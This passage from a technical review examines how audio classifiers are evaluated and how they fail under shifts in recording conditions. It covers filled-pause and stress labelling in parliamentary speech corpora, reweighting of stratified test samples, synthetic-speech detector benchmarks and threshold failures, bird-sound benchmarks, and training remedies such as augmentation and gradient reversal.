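A second annotator marked 10% of the Croatian and Serbian clips. Agreement between the two annotators, scored in the same way as the detector, was an F1 of 0.93 in Croatian and 0.89 in Serbian. The detector's F1 of 0.94 in Serbian is higher, but this is weak evidence that it is better than a person, because the doubly annotated Serbian clips contain only about 30 pauses and the difference comes to about three disagreements.

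Ljubešić and colleagues then had a phonetician examine 20 cases per language in which the annotator and the detector disagreed. The annotators had missed twice as many real pauses as the detector, and the detector had raised about 40% more false alarms than the annotators. The detector had missed real pauses about as often as it had raised false alarms. These ratios imply that when only the detector marked a pause, it was right about two-thirds of the time, and when only the annotator did, the annotator was right a little under 60% of the time.

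Many of the "false alarms" counted in the precision scores were thus real pauses. If two thirds of them were, the true precision in Croatian would be about 0.96 instead of 0.89. But the audit covered only 100 cases, and the phonetician knew three of the five languages well and relied on transcripts for the other two. An audit of disagreements also cannot find pauses that both the annotator and the detector missed, so the reported recall may still be too high.

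The main causes of false alarms were nasal sounds in Slovenian and Croatian, vowels in Serbian and Czech (for example a drawn-out "a", which is a conjunction in both languages), and nasal sounds and background noise in Polish. Pause rates from different parliaments therefore contain different kinds of error, which affects any comparison between them.

### Test clips chosen by the detector

Drawing half of the test clips from those the detector flagged inflates recall, because the sample then leaves out most of the unflagged clips, where missed pauses could be. In an invented example, a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 clips, and 900 of the flagged clips contain a pause. Another 180 clips with a pause are among the 9,000 it didn't flag, so its true recall is 900 out of 1,080, or 83%. If a tester randomly draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged clips and labels them by hand, the sample will contain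 on average about 180 detected pauses and 4 missed ones, which gives a recall of 98%.

| | All 10,000 clips | Sample of 200 + 200 | Sample after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed | 180 | 4 | 180 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 83% | 98% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The sampling does not bias precision, because every detection is in a flagged clip and the tester drew flagged clips at random. It does inflate recall, from 83% to 98%, because the tester checked one in five flagged clips but only one in 45 unflagged clips. Weighting each clip by the number of clips it represents corrects this. The 180 correct detections count five times each, for a total of 900, and the four misses count 45 times each, for a total of 180, so recall is 900 out of 1,080, or 83%.

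This is the standard estimator for stratified samples. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people make the final decision on each sampled item. A simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared a stratified sample with a random one on a task with a true recall of 0.950. Sampling sixty items from each of ten score bands gave an average of 0.951 with a spread of 0.014, while random sampling gave 0.952 with a spread of 0.034.

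The estimate is still uncertain after reweighting removes the bias. Four misses in 200 clips fit a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so the recall in the example could be anywhere from about two thirds to 95%. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of a stratified estimate as the sum of the groups' variances, each multiplied by the square of the group's share of the corpus. The unflagged clips make up 90% of the corpus and the flagged ones 10%, so the same sampling variance counts 81 times as much in the unflagged group. Testers estimating recall should therefore label mostly unflagged clips. Splitting those by the detector's score helps if the missed events have middling scores, but not if the detector gives them very low scores.

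Ljubešić and colleagues report unweighted scores, and the adjustment described here is an inference from their published figures. *ParlaSpeech 3.0* lists 323,514 detections in 3,110 hours of Croatian, or about 0.34 per 12 seconds, the average length of a Croatian test clip. The flagged test clips contained about 1.6 detections each, so the detector would flag roughly 22% of ordinary clips, rather than the 50% in the test set. A pause missed in an unflagged clip should therefore count about 3.5 times as much as one missed in a flagged clip. The published scores do not separate the pauses missed in flagged clips from those missed in unflagged clips. If all the missed pauses were in flagged clips, the reported recall is right. If they were all in unflagged clips, recall falls to the value in the last column.

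| Language | Reported recall, before cleaning | Estimated share of clips flagged | Lowest recall after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 94% | 22% | 82% |
| Serbian | 97% | 18% | 89% |
| Czech | 91% | 27% | 78% |
| Polish | 91% | 30% | 81% |

The true values are probably somewhere in between, because a long hesitant sentence can contain one pause that the detector finds and another that it misses. The detector is still useful at the lower end, but its F1 in Croatian would be 0.85 instead of 0.91. Anyone with the 1,600 labelled clips could quickly check this by counting the misses in each half separately.

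### A stress classifier that meets a dialect

The Croatian and Serbian corpora also carry automatic labels for word stress. *Identifying Primary Stress Across Related Languages and Dialects* (Ljubešić, Porupski and Rupnik, 2025) describes fine-tuning the same kind of encoder on 10,443 words from 46 speakers in the Croatian parliament, with the stressed syllable marked by hand. The paper compares the encoder with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which used measurements of pitch, loudness, sonority and duration. The table shows the share of words for which each model chose the right syllable, with the 95% interval for the encoder.

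| Test set | Words | Speakers | Fine-tuned encoder | Older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian parliament | 1,291 | 8 | 99.1% (98.6–99.6) | 74.0% |
| Serbian parliament | 580 | 40 | 99.3% (98.6–99.8) | 80.2% |
| Chakavian dialect | 324 | 4 | 88.9% (85.2–92.3) | 78.7% |
| Slovenian | 136 | 3 | 89.0% (83.1–94.1) | 72.1% |

Chakavian is a Croatian dialect group that did not shape the standard language, and the test words come from an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Ljubešić and colleagues found that the classifier's mistakes on Chakavian were most often due to the position of the stress being less clear, although two annotators had agreed on 96.2% of the words. They still attribute the drop in performance on Chakavian and Slovenian mainly to the training data, where most words are stressed on the first syllable. This is true of 78% of the Croatian and Serbian test words, but only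 66% of the Chakavian ones and 43% of the Slovenian ones, and most of the errors on Chakavian and Slovenian put the stress on the first syllable. In Slovenian the classifier often did so even when the speaker had clearly stressed a later one, because it had learned how often each syllable is stressed in the training data as well as what stress sounds like.

More Croatian training data would not fix the classifier's performance on Chakavian and Slovenian, where scores stopped improving after about 500 Croatian words. Scores on Croatian and Serbian kept rising slowly past 1,000. Ljubešić and colleagues suggest labelling a few hundred words of the new variety instead. However, the Chakavian recordings come from an audiobook and the Croatian ones from debates, so they differ in recording and speaking style as well as dialect.

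*ParlaSpeech 3.0* uses the classifier only for Croatian and Serbian, where the tests support it. But Croatian politicians come from all over the country, and the Croatian test had eight speakers. Even if overall accuracy is 99%, it could be much lower for the few politicians who speak with a strong regional accent.

### Finding bad labels without listening to everything

Phoneticians faced this problem before neural classifiers. In *Detecting gross alignment errors in the Spoken British National Corpus*, Baghai-Ravary, Grau and Kochanski (2011) worked with many hours of everyday English, recorded on cassettes in the early 1990s, in which word and sound boundaries had been marked automatically. One of them rated the alignment of 46 recordings from 0 to 10 by checking five seconds in every minute. They tried several automatic warning signs of bad alignment, such as loud audio labelled as silence,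 which together explained on average 66% of the variation in the ratings. The simplest sign, a run of sounds each assigned the shortest duration the aligner allows, was among the most useful. The aligner's own probability scores were of little use because they were similar for good and bad alignments.

Errors that vary by language are harder to handle. In *A Corpus for Large-Scale Phonetic Typology*, Salesky, Chodroff and colleagues (2020) labelled over 400 million speech sounds in Bible readings in 635 languages. For most languages they had only a universal program that converts each letter to a fixed sound. Measured against a better tool available for some languages, its phone error rate ranged from 18% for Tok Pisin to 100% for Tamil. Some errors were systematic and easy to correct, and relabelling cut the rate for Cebuano from 30.1% to 6.8%. For their case studies, Salesky and colleagues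 used only the 48 best readings.

A full manual audit is possible only for small corpora, and it finds problems that an earlier check missed. In *Phonetic Segmentation of the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive*, Chodroff, Pažon and colleagues (2024) corrected automatic alignments in 95 languages by hand. Although a listener had already confirmed that each recording matched its transcript, the team removed 64 files during the audit, some of which contained only noise, and one recording contained only the linguist's voice.

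### When the labels become data for other research

Researchers who use automatic labels usually report the classifier's F1 and then analyze the labels as if they were all correct. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found one that corrected for the errors. In one of their examples, a widely used program for detecting toxic comments was 92% accurate on 448,000 news comments, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression on its labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but this effect disappeared with human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues show that errors related to the other variables can push a result in any direction, contrary to the common belief that classifier errors only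 weaken real effects.

Porupski and colleagues faced the same issue in their study of filled pauses, which covers 1,001,787 utterances and 3,889 hours from the four parliaments. They cite an F1 of about 0.92 for the detector and do not correct for its errors. If a group of speakers produces λ pauses per minute, and the detector finds a share R of them and adds f false alarms per minute, the measured rate is Rλ + f. When R and f are the same for two groups, the missed pauses cancel out when the rates are compared, and the false alarms make the groups look more alike than they are. When R or f differs between the groups, the comparison can mislead.

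Correcting for the detector's errors does not change the ranking of the parliaments by pause rate. Porupski and colleagues measured 1.38 pauses per minute in Serbian, 1.82 in Croatian, 2.91 in Czech and 3.47 in Polish. Multiplying each rate by the detector's precision and dividing by its recall, using the lowest and highest recalls from the reweighting, gives ranges of 1.3 to 1.4, 1.7 to 2.0, 2.8 to 3.2 and 3.6 to 4.1, which do not overlap.

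Detector errors cannot explain the gender gap in Serbian and are unlikely to explain it in Croatian. Men's measured pause rate was about 41% of women's in Serbian and 53% in Croatian. In the worst case, men and women paused equally often, every missed pause was a man's, and every false alarm was a woman's. Even with the largest number of missed pauses that the reweighting allows, men's measured rate in Serbian would then be about 66% of women's, or 52% if the test clips happened to show only half of the misses. Both figures are well above the measured 41%. The same calculation gives 51% in Croatian, slightly below the measured 53%, so errors could explain that gap in theory, but only if almost all of them fell this way. The audit makes this even less likely, because most of the apparent false alarms were real pauses. The test clips are balanced by gender, so scoring the detector separately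 for men and women would replace this worst case with a measurement.

Detector errors can more easily account for smaller effects. Each step toward positive on the six-point sentiment scale went with 6% more pauses. A detector that found 90% of the pauses in positive speech and 85% in more negative speech would produce the same 6% even if speakers paused equally often in both. Such a difference in recall is plausible, because *ParlaSpeech 3.0* shows that politicians speak louder, higher and faster when their words are negative, but nobody has measured recall by sentiment. The sentiment labels are also automatic, which is another possible source of error. The narrow confidence intervals from a million utterances don't account for these errors, because they describe variation among speakers and assume that the counts are right.

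The study's largest effect was that each extra syllable per second went with 35.5% fewer pauses. Part of this association is arithmetic, because Porupski and colleagues computed speech rate as the number of vowels divided by the length of the audio, including pauses. Adding two half-second pauses to 70 syllables spoken in 14 seconds lowers the rate from 5.0 to 4.7 syllables per second. The detector may add to the association, since slow speech has more of the drawn-out vowels that the detector misclassifies as pauses.

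The stress labels have also been used in a study by Porupski and Ljubešić, who asked whether Croatian speakers who prefer early stress in verbs also prefer it in other kinds of word. From 11.3 million labelled words, they kept the 935,000 whose stress varies, meaning that the second most common position accounts for at least 10% of occurrences. An error rate of 0.9% over the whole corpus would mean about 100,000 wrong labels. Errors are most likely where the stress position cannot be guessed from the word itself, and if all of them fell on the words with varying stress, 11% of the labels in the study would be wrong. Ljubešić and colleagues leave the question of whether the classifier memorises words to future work, and hand-checking a sample of only the varying words would answer it.

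Speakers' stress preferences correlated strongly between verbs and adjectives (0.88) and between verbs and nouns (0.84). A classifier biased towards early stress for some voices would create the same pattern, because the bias would affect every word those people said, including adverbs. But preferences in adverbs correlated only weakly with those in the other three word classes (0.23 to 0.27), so such a bias is unlikely to explain most of the agreement.

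## Tests on recordings gathered from real use

The filled-pause detector had a known target, the debates of four parliaments, but users can send a synthetic-speech detector clips in any language from any phone or website. The fakes may also come from a generator released after the detector was trained. Laboratory corpora cannot cover all of this variation, so researchers have begun to collect the clips that people want checked.

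### Clips that people suspected were fake

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from suspicious media that journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public submitted to the non-profit website TrueMedia.org during 2024. They added posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The audio part has 56.5 hours in 42 languages, with 1,110 genuine files and 710 fake ones. People mostly submit what they cannot judge themselves, so both the genuine and the fake files are probably harder to classify than average.

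Seven people labelled the files by looking for the original source or a fact-checker's verdict, and they discarded any file they could not classify as genuine or fake. The team leader rechecked 342 audio labels and disagreed with 7.9% of them, nearly always about whether a file was clear enough to label. The leader disagreed about whether the audio was genuine or fake for only 0.6% of the 342 labels.

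The audio labels have a serious weakness because they depend partly on existing detectors. When the sources did not show whether a file was real or fake, Chandra and colleagues labelled it fake only if it had an audible sign of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors also rated it fake. A convincing fake that the commercial detectors missed could not be labelled fake this way. The team acknowledges this dependence, and it probably inflates the commercial detectors' scores in their tests.

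The researchers cut the files into four-second segments and ran three open detectors that had been almost perfect on ASVspoof 2019, a standard laboratory benchmark. They then fine-tuned each detector on 60% of the new data and tested it on the other 40%.

| Detector | AUC on ASVspoof 2019 | AUC on the new clips | AUC after fine-tuning | EER after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 17.0% |
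| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 20.9% |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 15.4% |

The average AUC fell by 48%, from almost 1 to 0.51, so the detectors could barely tell fake segments from genuine ones. At its usual threshold, P3 classified every segment as fake, which was correct for 36% of them.

The detectors fine-tuned on the target data serve as references for separating difficulty from transfer loss. For P3, difficulty accounts for 0.08 of the 0.42 drop in AUC, and transfer loss accounts for the other 0.34. The fine-tuned scores may be too high, because the collection includes slightly different copies of the same media, which would raise the scores if they appeared on both sides of the train-test split. The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 89%, only a little better than fine-tuned P3 (0.92 and 86%).

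Chandra and colleagues also listened to 2,000 segments to find out where the fine-tuned detectors failed. Accuracy was about 18% lower on segments with background music, and the detectors missed many more of the fakes. People who make fakes often add music, but a laboratory test would include fakes with music only if its designers had thought of it. Accuracy was also 35% lower on silent segments, possibly because of how they were labelled. If each segment takes its label from the whole file, a silence inside a fake recording counts as fake although it contains no synthetic speech.

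Music was present in only about a third of the errors. The new clips also differ from ASVspoof in their generators, languages, compression and difficulty, and the test cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

### One detector on 31 datasets

A collection of labelled datasets can separate the effects of some of these differences. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) assembled 31 datasets and noted features such as the language, the type of generator and whether the audio had been replayed through a loudspeaker. They tested one widely used detector, a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with an AASIST classifier, trained only on ASVspoof 2019. The detector labelled a clip fake if it estimated the probability of fakery to be above 0.5.

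The detector's median accuracy was 83%, but accuracy varied widely across datasets. It scored over 90% on the ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 data and 26% on a Japanese dataset. On two datasets built with diffusion generators, it scored 96% and 42%, so the type of generator alone did not predict the result. On environmental sounds, such as synthetic street noise, it averaged 38%. These accuracies are not fully comparable, because some datasets contain only fakes or only genuine clips, and a detector that labels every clip fake would score 100% on a dataset of only fakes.

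The lowest score, 2%, came from WaveFake, which contains real recordings that software reduced to spectrograms and then rebuilt as waveforms. *AUDDT* labels these clips genuine because the words and the voice are unchanged, while Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a more recent detector, labels them fake in training. If the test also labeled them fake, the older detector would be right on about 98% of them. This is annotation shift, because the definition of "fake" differs while the audio stays the same.

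One fake-speech detector labelled 82% of genuine recordings as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them. Video-call software cleans speech in a similar way, so a detector that reacts to traces of processing will label ordinary callers' speech as fake.

### An old threshold on a new corpus

The equal error rate (EER), the usual score for these detectors, would not show some of these failures, because evaluators use the test set's labels to set the threshold. Someone using a detector has no such labels and keeps the threshold that came with it.

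Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured the difference using a detector of the same design as the one in *AUDDT*. They set its threshold at the EER point on ASVspoof 2019, where the EER was 0.21%, and used the same threshold on In-the-Wild, a collection of clips of public figures, and on a sample from ASVspoof 2021. The last column is the average of the two error rates before it.

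| Target corpus | EER | Genuine clips rejected at the old threshold | Fake clips accepted at the old threshold | Average error at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

The detector still ranked the clips in In-the-Wild fairly well, and its EER of 11.2%, though worse than before, suggests that it was still usable. But almost all its scores had shifted, so at the old threshold it rejected about 15,700 of the 19,963 genuine clips, and only 43% of the clips it labeled fake were fake.

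The old threshold also shows that the detector's confidence means little. The score is the logarithm of the odds that a clip is genuine, so a threshold of 4.97 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. A clip scored as 98% likely to be genuine would count as fake, while *AUDDT*, with its threshold of 0.5, would accept it.

Zhou and Wang then tried to repair the detector without target labels. They first proved that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the EER unchanged, because every division of the clips that a threshold could produce on the old scores is still available on the new ones. Shifting or rescaling scores can make a fixed threshold work better, but it cannot improve the ranking. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for testing detectors, interprets high EERs as a sign of poor threshold calibration, which this proof rules out.

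The most effective of the seven corrections treats the quarter of target clips with the highest scores as genuine and the quarter with the lowest scores as fake, then fits a new shift and scale to separate the two groups. On In-the-Wild, this cut the average error from 39.5% to 24.4%. In the ASVspoof 2021 sample, 96% of the clips are fake, so even the top quarter is mostly fake, and the corrected detector accepted every clip as genuine, for an average error of 50%. The correction works only if the classes are roughly balanced, and someone with an unlabelled corpus doesn't know whether they are. None of the other corrections clearly helped on both corpora.

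### Genuine speech also moves the threshold

Benchmarks for fake speech usually vary the generators more than the genuine recordings. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, paired each of 164 generators with nine kinds of genuine speech and computed an EER for each pair. One detector's average EER ranged from 1% with read news sentences to 22% with interviews. The fakes were the same each time, so the differences came from the genuine speech. The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the news sentences come from VCTK, which also supplied the genuine speech in the detector's training data, ASVspoof 2019.

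In one example from Kwok and colleagues, replacing one test subset with another shifted the EER threshold from −3.78 to 1.95. Combining the two subsets gave a threshold of −3.67, which suits only the first. A single EER for a pooled test set is therefore a poor measure of performance on the smaller groups in it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection*, found a similar effect from the training data. They trained the same small network on top of a frozen WavLM encoder using two different training sets. One had more than 100 generators but few genuine speakers, and the other had fewer generators but much more varied genuine speech. They tested both versions on In-the-Wild.

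| Training data | Genuine clips | Fake clips | Fake probability at the EER threshold | Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many generators | 53,552 | 861,304 | 96% | 71% |
| Varied genuine speech | 50,131 | 273,176 | 3% | 75% |
| Both combined | 103,683 | 1,134,480 | not reported | 80% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the version trained on many generators mostly erred by calling genuine speech fake, while the version trained on varied genuine speech mostly erred by missing fakes. Fine-tuning the encoder on the combined data raised accuracy to 87%, compared with the 60% that always answering "genuine" would achieve.

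Pham and colleagues attribute the different thresholds to the variety of generators and genuine speech, but the two training sets also differ in class balance, with 16 fakes per genuine clip in the first and about five in the second. By Bayes' rule, this alone would move the threshold by about 0.47 on their logarithmic scale, roughly a sixth of the 2.83 gap. The rest could come from the variety of the data or from other differences between the sets.

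Two well-calibrated detectors should not need cut-offs as different as 96% and 3% on the same clips. Few studies in this field measure calibration directly. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving larger bins more weight. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) reports such an analysis for fake-speech detectors on 4,080 matched examples and finds most of the miscalibration near the top of the score range, where users are most likely to act on the scores.

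### Whether more data can close the gap

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that training on more kinds of recording cannot solve the problem, because combinations of conditions multiply faster than data can be collected. With ten kinds each of device, room, codec, speaking style and language, and 20 generators, there are two million combinations, and a single new codec adds 200,000 more. Berisha and colleagues call the resulting shortfall in data "coverage debt".

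They add that some combinations, such as bank calls, are legally or practically out of reach, and that average scores understate the risk because attackers look for the weakest combination. They also say that speech recognisers can rely on stable features of human speech, while the traces that separate synthetic from genuine speech vary between conditions and shrink as generators improve. Some overlap between synthetic and genuine speech may eventually be impossible to remove with any amount of data.

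Their evidence is Kwok and colleagues' results, regrouped by the year each generator was released. The strongest detector had low error rates on generators from 2019 and 2021, modest ones on those from 2022 and much higher ones on those from 2024, especially when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media. But the detector's training data stayed the same, so the experiment shows that an old detector becomes outdated without testing whether new data would help. All 35 generators from 2024 also come from four corpora, so some of the increase in errors may be due to how those corpora were made.

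The point about attackers has stronger support. The same detector had an average EER of 8%, but the average was 64% against the hardest generator for each kind of genuine speech. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells a detector, also report that systems that catch one new generator may miss another.

The counting argument assumes that a detector must encounter every combination. If it can learn what a codec does to speech from one generator and apply this to the others, the data it needs grows with the sum of the categories (70 in the example), not their product. *Teffic-Audio* is the best test of this so far. It combined 14 corpora of fake speech with five corpora of additional genuine speech, and tested on 14 benchmark sets with one common threshold. The table gives the EERs after each successive improvement to the training.

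| Training | All 14 test sets | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged fake-speech corpora | 7.2% | 1.4% | 19.7% |
| Plus equal shares for each generator and source | 6.5% | 1.2% | 17.8% |
| Plus more genuine speech | 5.4% | 1.2% | 13.6% |
| Plus one common set of artificial distortions | 5.9% | 1.2% | 17.8% |
| Plus a much wider set of distortions | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Merging corpora was not enough, as Berisha and colleagues would expect. The largest improvement came from randomly adding echo, noise, music, codec distortion and packet loss to the training clips. This needs no new recordings, and it multiplies the combinations in training because any distortion can be applied to any clip. That weakens the claim that data collection can never keep up with the variety of recording conditions, at least for those that software can imitate.

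The 1.5% is an optimistic forecast for new audio because the training data include the official training parts of several of the test benchmarks. The training data do not include In-the-Wild or SONAR, two of the 14 test sets, and the EERs there were 1.3% and 0.3%, compared with 11.2% and 46.1% for a wav2vec 2.0 detector with an AASIST classifier. *DetectZoo* reports 1.2% on In-the-Wild for another large detector, so the gap on that corpus has almost closed. But its clips date from 2022 or earlier, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a generator that appears next year.

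Using one threshold for all 14 sets makes the test stricter than the usual one, which gives each set its own. Whispeak, a commercial system on the same leaderboard, has an average EER of 3.0% with separate thresholds but 8.1% with a common one. For *Teffic-Audio*, the figures are 1.2% and 1.5%. But the common threshold was chosen using the test labels, so nobody has yet shown that *Teffic-Audio*'s threshold would hold on a new corpus.

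In May 2026, the ImageCLEF challenge tested detectors on fakes made by rival teams. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a perfect score on those fakes and on one set of genuine recordings, but 0.89 on another genuine set. Before submitting, the team added a rule based on the files' sample rate, so the result may depend partly on how the audio was prepared. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2025) considers false alarms on genuine speech unavoidable for any detector, which is consistent with the evidence so far. Broader training has greatly reduced errors under known conditions, but the warning about unfamiliar generators still applies.

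### Birds recorded by unattended microphones

In speech, the source corpus usually has careful labels and the target has weak ones or none. BirdSet, a collection of bird sounds, does the reverse, with weak labels for roughly 528,000 training recordings of nearly 10,000 species and exact expert labels for about 170,000 calls in over 400 hours of test audio. Its test scores are therefore a more reliable measure of accuracy than most in speech, but label errors in the training data add to the difficulty.

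Rauch and colleagues cut the test recordings into five-second segments and counted a species as present in a segment if its call lasted more than half a second there. The table gives results for ConvNext, a convolutional network trained on the whole collection. The second column is an estimate of how often the average species occurs, calculated from the published counts of calls, segments and species.

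| Site | Calls per species per 100 segments | AUC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 4.1 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Sierra Nevada | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Hawaii | 6.5 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Peru | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

Average precision depends on how common a class is, so it ranks the sites differently from AUC. New York has the highest AUC but lower average precision than the High Sierra, where each species is much more common in the recordings. Hawaii's scores are low even though its species are the most common. Rauch and colleagues attribute the low scores in Hawaii and Peru to overlapping calls and local background noise, which the training recordings rarely contain.

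Labelled field recordings are too scarce to train a reference model on, so researchers cannot measure how much of the difficulty is transfer loss. They did test whether unfamiliar species were the cause, by training a separate model for each site on recordings of only that site's species. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) points out that this removes the effect of unfamiliar species. ConvNext's average scores were almost the same, with an AUC of 0.83 after training on the site's species and 0.85 after training on everything, which rules out that explanation. The remaining errors come from other causes, such as the microphones, the weak training labels or the change from one bird per recording to several at once.

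*BIRB* (Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that separates more of these causes. A model first learns to turn bird sounds into vectors, using recordings from the same website. The tester then averages the vectors of one to 16 example clips of a species and ranks every clip in a search corpus by similarity to that average. The score is the AUC of the ranking, so a change in class balance between corpora does not directly alter it.

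To isolate recording shift, *BIRB* provides two search corpora for each region, one of targeted recordings from the website and one of field recordings. Both use the same species and example clips, so a lower score on the field recordings is probably due to the difference in audio. To test the effect of rare classes, Hamer and colleagues left only ten training recordings for each species from the New York site. To test new classes, they removed all species found in the Hawaiian and the Colombian and Costa Rican recordings from the training data.

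The comparison between targeted and field recordings still does not separate the effect of recording conditions from the effect of label quality. Software picks the loudest moments of each targeted recording and labels them with the tagged species, but another bird may be calling. These errors pull the AUC on targeted recordings towards 0.5, so the measured gap between targeted and field recordings is smaller than the effect of the change in audio.

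Both bird benchmarks use scores that need no threshold, so neither would reveal a threshold failure like the one on In-the-Wild. A biologist who wants to count calls still has to choose a threshold. At the average rate for a species in the New York recordings, a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 2% would be right in only about one in nine detections.

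## Trials of remedies for recording differences

Some remedies for recording differences need no data from the target corpus, because engineers prepare the classifier for unfamiliar audio in advance. Others need unlabelled target audio, and still others need some labelled target clips. No remedy can correct a difference in labelling rules without target labels.

The size of a reported gain depends partly on how the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. If they kept the settings that scored highest on labelled target clips, the reported gain is too high, because a user without target labels could not have made that choice. The gain also depends on the baseline. A method that beats training on one corpus may do no better than training on all the labelled corpora together.

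### Distorting the training clips

Augmentation means adding noise, echo or codec distortion to the training clips. Choosing the distortions requires guessing what the target recordings will sound like. In Derrida and colleagues' tests on coded speech, training on the matching codec recovered most of the lost accuracy, while training on other distortions hardly helped.

Training with the wrong kind of distortion can make a classifier worse. For *Fake Speech Wild* (2025), Xie, Fu and colleagues collected 254 hours of real and synthetic Chinese speech from 128 accounts on Bilibili, Douyin, Ximalaya and YouTube. They trained a detector with a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder on three pooled public corpora, then retrained it with seven kinds of distortion. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) for four of these distortions. The average EER also covers the test sets of the three training corpora.

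| Distortion of the training clips | In-the-Wild | Fake Speech Wild | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Noise, music, other voices or echo | 3.6% | 19.1% | 4.7% |
| Steady artificial noise | 6.0% | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Three artificial distortions in sequence | 2.4% | 23.4% | 5.8% |
| Three artificial distortions, plus noise, music, voices or echo | 2.8% | 27.4% | 7.0% |

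All seven kinds of distortion lowered the error on In-the-Wild and raised it on the social media clips. Xie and colleagues don't explain the opposite effects. A lack of compressed speech in training is unlikely to be the reason, because one of the public corpora already contained speech processed with MP3 and other codecs. The much wider set of distortions in *Teffic-Audio* worked very well, but distortions that help on one target corpus may not help on another.

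When the difference between two corpora is known, engineers can try to remove it directly. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) trained frustration detectors on acted speech, with all settings chosen by cross-validation within that speech, and tested them on calls to a clinical voice agent. Every version scored 6.1 to 11.3 points lower on the calls than on held-out acted speech, and giving both corpora the same bandwidth did not reduce the gap. The best detector still beat a classifier that only counted words, scoring 70.0% against 58.0%.

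### Pooling corpora and hiding which is which

Training on several corpora exposes a classifier to more conditions, but it also lets the classifier learn the peculiarities of each corpus. In *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on fake-speech detectors. They used a domain-adversarial network (DANN), which trains the encoder through gradient reversal to remove information about which corpus a clip came from. The table shows equal error rates (EERs). The two ASVspoof 2021 test sets have no silence, so a detector cannot use it as a shortcut.

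| Training | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2021, phone speech | ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.3% | 4.6% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.7% | 12.7% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Both, pooled | 2.3% | 8.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Both, with gradient reversal | 2.0% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 4.9% |

Pooling lowered the average error but nearly doubled the error on ASVspoof 5 compared with training on that corpus alone. Gradient reversal outperformed pooling on all four test sets, whereas Derrida and colleagues found no reliable advantage for DANN or MMD over pooled training.

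The gain depends heavily on the strength of the reversal. With a third corpus in the training data, the average error was 5.5% with plain pooling, 4.7% with a weak reversal and 5.4% with one five times as strong. Dao and colleagues compared the two strengths on the test sets, and In-the-Wild served as both validation and test data, so the reported gain is probably too high. With the stronger reversal, the vectors no longer formed visible clusters by corpus. Its higher error suggests that it also removed information that helps to detect fakes, such as the type of generator.

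### Training against worst-case changes

Adversarial training shares a word with domain-adversarial networks but works differently. For each training clip, it computes the small change to the spectrogram that would mislead the classifier most, then trains the classifier to give nearly the same answer anyway. The loss is

L(f(x), y) + γL(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where f(x) is the classifier's output for spectrogram x, y is the label and δ is the misleading change. No value in the spectrogram may change by more than a limit ε. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises a difference between the answers for the clean and altered clips. The full method also shifts the network's weights slightly in the worst direction during training.

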